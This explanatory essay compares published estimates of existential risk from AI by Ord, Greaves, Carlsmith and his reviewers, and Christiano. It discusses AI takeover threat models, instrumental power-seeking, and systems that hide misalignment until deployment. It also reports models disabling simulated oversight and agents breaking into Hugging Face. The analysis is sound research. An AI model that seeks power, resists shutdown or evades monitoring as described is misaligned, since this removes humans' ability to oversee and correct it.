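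Ord considered that the danger might be smaller because people would presumably refuse to finish building a system that was obviously likely to cause a catastrophe. He did not find this very reassuring, because states built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do, and because he expected the evidence about AI to remain ambiguous. Developers would then disagree about the danger, and those with the lowest estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

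Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone is harmed. If an asteroid were approaching, that moment would be the last chance to launch a mission to deflect it. An AI system that became unstoppable in 2115 and killed everyone in 2130 would therefore count within his hundred years, even though everyone would still be alive when that period ended.

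His figures also allow for humanity's efforts to protect itself. He expected near misses and visible advances in technology to alarm people into action. If the world mostly kept ignoring the risks, he thought the total risk would be about 1 in 3. Someone who shared all of Ord's beliefs but gave this "business as usual" figure would therefore seem twice as pessimistic. The AI figure would not necessarily double, because the 1 in 3 covers every cause and people might be better at reducing some risks than others. Ord preferred the lower number for his table because a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define over a century.

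It is less clear which AI catastrophes the 1 in 10 includes. Ord concentrated on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual process in which people hand more and more power to AI systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the estimate might cover all of these or only some. If it covers only a seizure of control, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10. Part of the additional risk could be counted in the table under "other human-caused risks", which includes dystopian scenarios and so might include a dictatorship that used obedient AI to make itself permanent.

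### Ord's later views

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his main figures and said that none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

When Ord wrote the book, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents that pursued victory over any opponent and had learned nothing about human values. By 2024, the leading systems were language models, which had learned a great deal about human values from their training text and did not inherently pursue goals. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from language models. Companies have since done so, which makes the shift to language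 models less reassuring than it was.

In *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a later podcast from The Generalist, Ord still put the total risk this century at roughly 1 in 6. When Wiblin interviewed him again in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative AI", meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. He also called for a moratorium on superintelligence.

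The calculation Ord gave in 2020 no longer fits his stated timeline. A 50% chance of such systems by 2038 implies a much higher chance by 2120, unless he thinks they will probably never arrive if they have not arrived by 2038. If he now gave them a 90% chance by 2120, and still gave humanity an 80% chance of keeping control of its future, the overall risk would be 18% (0.90 × 0.20). He may have become more optimistic about humanity keeping control, and 18% would in any case be within the factor of three he allowed for.

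### Greaves's four definitions

Ord's estimate can mean different things because "potential" has several possible readings. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compared four ways to define existential catastrophe. She showed how they differ with an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses advanced technology to entrench itself, leaving about a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it.

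This takeover is not an existential catastrophe if the term means only human extinction. That definition is clear, and people can apply it without deciding what makes a future good, but Greaves found that it needs several changes. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will become uninhabitable, so the extinction has to be premature. It also would not be a disaster in itself if humans gradually evolved into another species or moved to another planet. Her revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It still leaves out outcomes that worry researchers just as much, such as a permanent dictatorship or a nuclear war whose survivors never regain advanced technology.

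Another option is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The dictatorship then counts if it lasts, but not if the 1% chance of overthrow happens, so nobody living under it could be sure whether it was an existential catastrophe. The definition also includes some strange cases. Helping a stranger across a road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and this could lead by chance to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this, because nobody could have foreseen the result and classifying the act this way gives people no reason to stop helping strangers.

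She prefers to use expected value, which is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each one is. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value as things stand, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the loss that C would cause, and the expression in square brackets is the loss that extinction would cause. The threshold α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable.

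Suppose immediate extinction scores 0 and the outlook before the takeover scores 100. If a lasting dictatorship scores 5, and there is a 1% chance of an overthrow that would restore the score to 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover lowers the expected value by about 94 points, which exceeds either threshold, so people can call it an existential catastrophe without waiting to see how it ends. If rebels later succeeded, Greaves would call their victory an "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

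The drawback of this approach is that people must agree on whose probabilities to use and on how an event changes them. Suppose only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it. When everyone else finds out, they expect a much worse future, although the discovery has done no harm. Greaves therefore asks what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. By that test, the catastrophe was the takeover, even though most people did not know then that it was permanent. This fits Ord's rule that the catastrophe happens at the point of no return.

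Bostrom and Ord use the loss of humanity's potential as a test that covers extinction, collapse and dystopia, but Greaves thinks the test is only as clear as the meaning of "potential". If potential means the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping has not reduced it, because that future is still possible. Potential might instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity always acted in the best possible way. But a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because humanity will not act that way, so this reading leaves out the reason it is a catastrophe. The remaining reading is expected value, and Greaves concludes that using that term directly would be less confusing.

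Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. This condition excludes an unrealistic case in which a sadist briefly creates and tortures an astronomical number of people, and then life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the value of everything that came later, but humanity would still have its future.

### Three test cases

The difference between extinction and lost potential is easiest to see in outcomes where people survive without control, or where something worthwhile outlives them.

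| Outcome | Are all humans dead? | Has humanity lost its potential? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, but a flourishing successor civilization continues | Yes | No, if the successors' future is about as valuable |
| Humans live well but never again decide their future | No | Depends on the value of self-government and on what else they lose |
| Civilization collapses and recovers after 10,000 years | No | Usually not in hindsight, but it may have seemed so at the time |

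Suppose that the last human dies in 2100 and that machines then build a civilization that flourishes for millions of years. A forecaster who had predicted the death of all humans would be right. But if the machines are sentient, this would not count as extinction even under Greaves's repaired definition, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues. Even if the machines felt nothing, the outcome could, in her view, still not be an existential catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives. To judge the case, a forecaster has to decide whether machines can have experiences and whether it matters that humans in particular inherit the future.

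The verdict could be the same even if the machines had killed eight billion people to get started. The killings would be a monstrous crime, but on a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, they could be a small loss compared with millions of years of flourishing.

In the second case, AI systems govern the world kindly. People are healthy and content, but no human decision will ever again affect the direction of civilization. Whether this is a loss of potential depends on how much of a future's value comes from people choosing it for themselves. If self-government is worth 30 points out of 100, losing it falls short of both of Greaves's thresholds, 50% and 90%. If it is worth 60, the loss passes only the 50% threshold.

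Ord described his 10% as the chance that humanity loses control of the future "in a negative way". He also said that people could come through the arrival of superhuman AI by keeping control or by making sure that the AI systems built a future that was excellent from a human point of view. A sufficiently good AI government might therefore not count towards his 10%.

Humans might live comfortably on Earth while AI systems used the rest of the reachable universe for something worthless. Someone who wants as much total welfare as possible would say humanity had lost nearly all its potential, but someone who cares mainly about how well existing people live might see little loss.

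In the third case, a disaster leaves no civilization anywhere, as was true 15,000 years ago, and people rebuild it ten thousand years later. The gap removes about 1% of civilization's time if it would otherwise have lasted a million years, and half if it would have lasted only 20,000. But if the survivors' chance of rebuilding, judged just after the collapse, was only 5%, the collapse would have destroyed most of the expected value of the future. It would then have been an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, even though people eventually recovered.

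Ord would count a collapse as existential if the survivors were more likely to die out than to rebuild. He thinks their chances of rebuilding would be good, because civilization arose independently more than five times. Wiblin replied that the industrial revolution happened only once. A rebuilt civilization might also have very different values, and people would disagree about whether that was a loss.

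Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark for other catastrophes, but she notes that some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and that others think the world would be better without humans because they do so much harm to animals. These people might not regard early extinction as a great loss, but they could still regard a permanent, AI-enabled dictatorship as one. They would need a different benchmark, and their probability of an existential catastrophe could differ from Ord's even if they expected the same events.

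Changing the definition from extinction to lost potential can raise or lower a forecast. A forecaster might give a 4% chance that humans die out and leave nothing of value, a 2% chance that they die out but have flourishing successors, and a 6% chance that they live well without governing themselves. Their probability of human extinction is 6%. Their probability of lost potential is only 4% if they think the successors are as good as humans and self-government matters little. It rises to 10% if they consider self-government essential for humans but still accept the successors, and to 12% if they think the future has value only when humans direct it.

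## Joe Carlsmith's estimate for permanent disempowerment

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied six probabilities to reach his estimate, whereas Ord multiplied two to reach his 1 in 10. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Carlsmith first made public in April 2021, estimates the chance that AI systems would take power from nearly all humans by 2070, permanently and against their wishes, and that this would ruin humanity's future. This could happen without anyone dying. Carlsmith put the chance at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

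| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the premises above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility**: people can build advanced planning systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives**: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty**: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
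| **Damage**: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment**: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe**: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Dividing the result by the 65% for feasibility gives about 8%, the chance of catastrophe if people can build the systems. Ord's comparable figure was 20%, but he considered more capable systems and a deadline about fifty years later.

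### Systems that make plans

Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They can also predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if they acquired more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but can't make these predictions, because it models only the board. A system could have all three properties without being an AGI, since it has to excel only at some tasks.

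Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for feasibility mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research. One of their models gave a probability above 65% for AI that would transform the world by 2070.

He expected strong incentives to build systems that can plan and broadly understand the world, because many valuable tasks, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seem to need both abilities. Planning might also emerge as a by-product of training for something else. He kept 20% for the possibility that narrower tools would handle most tasks, since people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

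Companies have since built agents from language models, so both premises seem more likely than they did in 2021. If they were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the overall estimate would be 9.9%.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

An AI system can do unintended harm without threatening humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A, though its designers wanted it to supply town B too. This might do serious harm, but engineers could correct it. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to supply town A better, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from the grid.

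Carlsmith expects systems with faulty objectives to behave in this second way by default. The reason is "instrumental convergence", the idea that the same few means help to achieve a very wide range of ends. By power, he means roughly whatever helps many different agents to achieve many different objectives, so power is useful almost by definition. An agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them, whatever it counts as good. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he lists five things that would help with most goals:

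- continuing to exist
- keeping its present objectives
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

A system that understood its situation could work this out for itself. It would not have to hate people or value power for its own sake.

Carlsmith found a rudimentary example in an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders learned to take the blocks and lock them in place as barricades. When the seekers began using ramps to climb over, the hiders learned to take the ramps first. The blocks and ramps were resources because controlling them affected who won, so the example shows that agents can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it. However,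 the researchers were not trying to prevent this, whereas the developers of a powerful system presumably would.

One objection is that most people understand the uses of power but do not devote their lives to getting it. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Many kinds of power might be that easy for a very capable AI system to get.

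Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution rewarded it, and AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith thinks this often misses the point, since power would be useful to a planner however the planner came to exist. But he takes seriously the argument that developers who tried to build systems that avoid seeking power might succeed, since evolution did not have that aim. For instance, they might train a system never to consider plans for gaining power. He calls this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring a useful option it could recognise.

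### Why aligned systems might be harder to build

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would avoid seeking power in every physically possible situation. But he gave the alignment difficulty premise a probability of only 40%, because it concerns just the situations that a system will actually meet. Developers can restrict those situations, monitor the system and limit its abilities. Strong training against visible power-seeking might also help considerably.

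The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive to use. If a system tried to seize control during testing, most developers would have good reasons not to release it, so either the problem has to escape notice or someone has to accept the risk. A system could hide the problem by behaving well until it was in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's premises, notes that this kind of deception requires some systems to be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be, particularly with developers watching for it.

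### From a trillion dollars to permanent disempowerment

The damage premise sets a threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, totaled across all the systems involved. Carlsmith compares this to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a disaster could exceed the threshold many times over without coming close to an existential catastrophe.

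Because of this threshold, the disempowerment premise covers the step from a very large harm to an existential one. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance of the trillion-dollar damage and a 5.4% chance of disempowerment. He therefore gave people a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment if AI systems did this much damage by seeking power.

He gave the damage premise a 65% probability. Smaller failures would probably come first and might prompt people to act, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. But some developers would be much less careful than others, and their competitors would feel pressure to follow them.

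After the damage, people could still recall products, pass laws, sign treaties or ban certain systems. Countries have given up profitable or powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and scientists could probably have taken human cloning much further without ethical objections. But correction takes time, and AI might improve too fast for it to work. Safer systems might also cost more or work less well, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Some dangerous systems might behave well for years after release and seek power only when other failures had weakened society enough to make success likely.

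### Why disempowerment might not be a catastrophe

Carlsmith uses a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's, so permanent disempowerment counts as one only if the AI systems in charge would create a much worse future than humans would have. He gave a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would meet this definition.

The remaining 5% covers the chance that the AI systems would do well. All sufficiently intelligent beings might converge on similar values, perhaps because those values are correct, though Carlsmith doubts this. A program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and it would not conclude that it should win or help the poor. But AI systems might also learn to cooperate for their own reasons, keep some of the values their makers intended, or be conscious and live happily.

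Carlsmith's estimate covers only a loss of power that nobody intended. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI systems forever. Sharing power with them might turn out to be the right choice, particularly if they have experiences and interests of their own, but he wants humanity to make that choice deliberately.

### The revised estimate and the reviewers

Carlsmith warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the note that raised the estimate to more than 10%, he did not give a new probability for each premise, so it is unclear which ones he had changed his mind about.

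The estimate also covers only part of what people mean by AI doom. It leaves out the misuse of obedient AI systems and a gradual loss of human influence to systems that never seek power. A reader commenting on the announcement of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that such a narrow definition may give a false sense of security. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, gave Carlsmith's event a probability of 30% and any existential catastrophe involving AI a probability of 35–40%.

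Lifland was one of twelve reviewers whose answers Open Philanthropy published. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the foundation asked for rough subjective probabilities and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used a shorter version of the argument in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but also gave quick estimates for all six premises. The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist who gave an overall figure below 0.001% but may have misread one of the premises.

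| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
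| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
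| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

All twelve reviewers estimated the probability of the same event by the same deadline, yet the highest estimate was almost four million times the lowest. Seven gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five gave estimates above it.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought the systems would probably not exist by 2070 but would almost certainly do great damage if they existed and the other conditions held. The engineer thought almost the reverse.

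Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith about incentives, alignment difficulty and damage, but his estimate was ten times lower because he disagreed on the other three premises. Both he and Tarsney thought an AI takeover might not amount to doom. Aschenbrenner gave the catastrophe premise only 50% because he thought the values of systems that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human values. Tarsney lowered Carlsmith's figure for this premise to 80% because, in some of these scenarios, humans perhaps should have given the systems power voluntarily.

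### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares argued that multiplying a long series of probabilities tends to give a low answer whatever the subject. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

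Multiplying is still correct if each probability takes full account of the steps before it. People often fail to do this when several steps depend on the same hidden cause. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities: either AI is hard to control or it is easy. If it is hard, each of two failures has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, either failure has a 50% chance, so a careless forecaster would multiply 0.50 by 0.50 and get 25%. The true chance of both is

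0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.41

The first failure is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the forecaster should have raised the chance of the second from 50% to 82%.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. In an appendix to his report, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak test, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones, and he did not think it did much to remove any bias. In his reply to Soares, he argued that some predictions require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, and that multiplying is right in those cases. He thought that AI arriving, alignment being hard and people failing to cope were separate enough for their probabilities to be multiplied too.

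Soares also pointed out that one can instead argue from the conditions for survival. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of doom. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. Likewise, a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises in his own argument were false. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases, while Soares thought they deserved much more.

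The reviewers' answers suggest how large the effect is. Soares's quick numbers for the six premises multiply to 69%, while his three-premise version gives 77%. Kokotajlo's six multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, about half as high again. The same proportional increase would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to almost 8%. The bias could be larger for someone whose individual probabilities are lower, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 5% and 77%.

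Much of that difference comes from Soares's view that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, because a small improvement in reasoning could suddenly let a system do much more. Humanity might therefore never get a costly warning, and he expects it would waste one if it did. His example is Covid-19, which did not lead governments to ban the research most likely to create dangerous viruses. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling" but answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that turned many people against nuclear power. He conceded that trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had assumed, and considered raising his 40% for disempowerment. Doubling it to 80% would double the overall estimate to about 10%.

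### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate in the table. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1% would give an overall risk of about 1 in 7,800, so this one disagreement changes the estimate more than any plausible correction for the number of steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that this shows AI systems would pursue it, let alone until humanity had permanently lost control.

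Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but care too much about people to take it from them. The argument therefore depends on systems whose values are badly wrong, since a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

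Writers who expect more serious errors often point to training that rewards the wrong thing. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that this would be a danger if developers had to program goals as simple formulas, but language models already understand a lot about morality. When he put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused to give anyone tumours and gave the right moral reasons.

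Thorstad is also unconvinced by cases of a system learning the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that a system with much broader training would be less likely to make such a mistake, and that no known example comes close to the error needed for a catastrophe.

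Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and argue that most possible reward functions (rules for scoring what an agent does) favour keeping options open. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs. His central objection is that even if agents do prefer to keep their options open, it does not follow that they would disempower humanity to do so.

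Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque is a partial answer to Thorstad, since it suggests that people's restraint depends on how hard power is to get as well as on their ethics. But picking up a cheque hurts no one, and Thorstad is asking about power gained by harming others. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that he gave too little attention in his report to the trade-offs an AI system would face when deciding whether to seek power, including the chance of failure.

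GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a system that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. Some models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These cases support Carlsmith's claim that AI systems will seek power as a means to other goals, but not the much stronger claim that they will seek enough to disempower humanity.

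## Paul Christiano's separate numbers for takeover, death and a ruined future

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published a list of his best guesses about AI risk. He gave three different probabilities because people were using "doom" for different events. At the time he headed the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and he had earlier run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his list with diagrams.

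| Event | Probability | How he divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other mistakes |

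Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. A takeover meant a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. The "other mistakes" included humanity creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy" during very fast technological change.

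The ten years start when powerful AI exists, so they have no fixed dates. Christiano gave no deadline for takeover, but he later said almost all of its probability fell within the same ten years.

Christiano's figures already allow for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would raise his 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans build to about 50%. He doubted that this scenario was fully coherent, since companies would fix some of the problems in order to sell a good product. Another LessWrong user put the chance of disaster above 95% if society's response proved ineffective. That estimate assumes that whatever people tried had failed, so it should be higher than one that assumes they tried nothing and might have been lucky.

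Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and he did not recommend deferring even to the 15%, the only number related to his daily work. The gap between 20% and 22% is therefore not meaningful. The gap between 22% and 46% is sounder because he counted every takeover as a ruined future, so a ruined future must be at least as likely as a takeover.

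### How the events overlap

The three main figures add up to 88%, but many futures count toward more than one of them. Subtracting the overlaps gives five mutually exclusive outcomes.

| Outcome | AI takeover? | Most humans dead within ten years? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with mass death | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Takeover without mass death | Yes | No | 11% |
| Mass death without takeover | No | Yes | 9% |
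| Ruined future with neither | No | No | 15% |
| None of these | No | No | 54% |

Christiano's p(doom) is therefore about 20% if doom means that most people die, and about 50% if it means that humanity ruins its future. His probability of literal extinction within the ten years would be somewhat below 20%, since some people might survive a disaster that killed most of the population. More than half of the 46% (24 percentage points) involves no AI takeover. Christiano would not describe all of that portion as harm "from AI", because some of it comes from other technologies that AI helps people develop too quickly. One reader, whose own figure for a ruined future was 80–90%, had assumed Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%.

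The table's divisions are less exact than they look. "Takeover without mass death" includes takeovers in which most people die after the first ten years. A reader pointed out that if such delayed deaths had a 3% probability, most humans would die in 64% of takeovers (14 ÷ 22) instead of half. Christiano also treated mass death without a takeover as nearly always meaning extinction, which he later called imprecise. If the survivors recovered in a third of those cases, the 46% would fall to 43%.

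A future in the last row is not necessarily good either. A comment on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* describes a dictatorship in which one immortal person uses AI to hold all political power. This would clearly be bad, but whether it was irreversibly bad would depend on how the dictator's mind changed over the centuries.

The split between the first two rows depends on how AI rulers would treat people. Christiano thought humans might survive because the systems cared about them a little, perhaps because they had learned ordinary morality in training. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely. Levin replies in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He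 argues that people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect of explosive industrial growth unless they lost all their power almost at once.

Someone persuaded by Levin would divide the 22% differently between the first two rows but would have no reason to change the total. That division matters a great deal for forecasts that everyone will die, but Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements of this kind should rarely change what people do, and Christiano said the chance of literal extinction mattered little to his own choice of work.

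In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by that date therefore made up at least three quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's equivalent share is at most 43% (20 ÷ 46), and lower if some people survive the mass deaths. Christiano's p(doom) is almost four times Buterin's, but his probability of extinction may be only about twice as high. The comparison is rough because Christiano's ten years could end before or after 2050.

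### How an interview became "50% doom"

Christiano wrote his list largely because people had misread numbers he gave in an interview on the Bankless podcast, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). When the hosts asked him how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was, he said there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, according to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023).

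He then said he expected change to accelerate over about a year, and that many later problems might "feel like AI problems" because they would follow so soon. He said this might bring the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI up to 50/50. His written list gives the two answers separately, with 11% for a takeover in which most people die and 46% for a ruined future from any of the causes he considered.

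Most of the press coverage appeared on May 3, 2023, about a week after Christiano published the list. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, printed only the larger figure and omitted the 10–20% he had given for the narrower event. The article quoted his remark about problems that feel like AI problems, and presented the 50% as a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity".

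Other journalists emphasized different figures from the same interview. Business Insider put 50% in the headline and both figures in the text. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) also gave both figures but put the lower one in the headline. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of the lower range. David Hoffman, one of the podcast's hosts, had already told subscribers that Christiano's answer was 10–20%. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman described the event as misalignment leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", which is broad enough to include a takeover that killed nobody.

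In March 2023, the blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10–20%. He later gave both that range and 50% in the same interview, with no sign that his view had changed. Someone who saw the list and then a headline with the 50% figure could easily have concluded that he had become far more pessimistic within two months.

Press coverage of his move into government repeated the larger number. When the US Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute in April 2024, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced him as having once predicted a 50% chance of "doom for humanity", and gave the 10–20% figure further down. A month earlier, when staff at the institute's parent agency were reportedly objecting to his appointment, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*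 had credited him with a 50/50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity". This was a serious error, because he had put the chance that even *most* people would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and 26 points of his 46% for a ruined future covered outcomes in which most people would still be alive at the end of that period.

### Whether disempowerment is doom

Christiano gave separate probabilities for takeover, death and a ruined future, so he did not have to decide whether a single number should include futures in which humans survive but are not in control. People who give a single number disagree about whether to include those futures.

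The LessWrong post that asked people to "taboo" p(doom), or explain what they mean without using the term, describes a future in which everyone who is born lives a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have achieved. Total utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, would consider this loss almost as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks failing to create a happy person is nothing like killing one might worry much more about permanent totalitarian rule or enormous suffering.

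One commenter on the post traced the confusion to older arguments about AI. Researchers used to expect that an AI system with slightly wrong values would almost certainly kill everyone, so they had little need for a category between full success and extinction. Language models made an intermediate outcome more plausible, because they learn a good deal from human writing and might keep the universe for themselves but let people live. Another explanation is that early researchers cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present, while many who joined after ChatGPT did not and used p(doom) for nearer and more violent outcomes.

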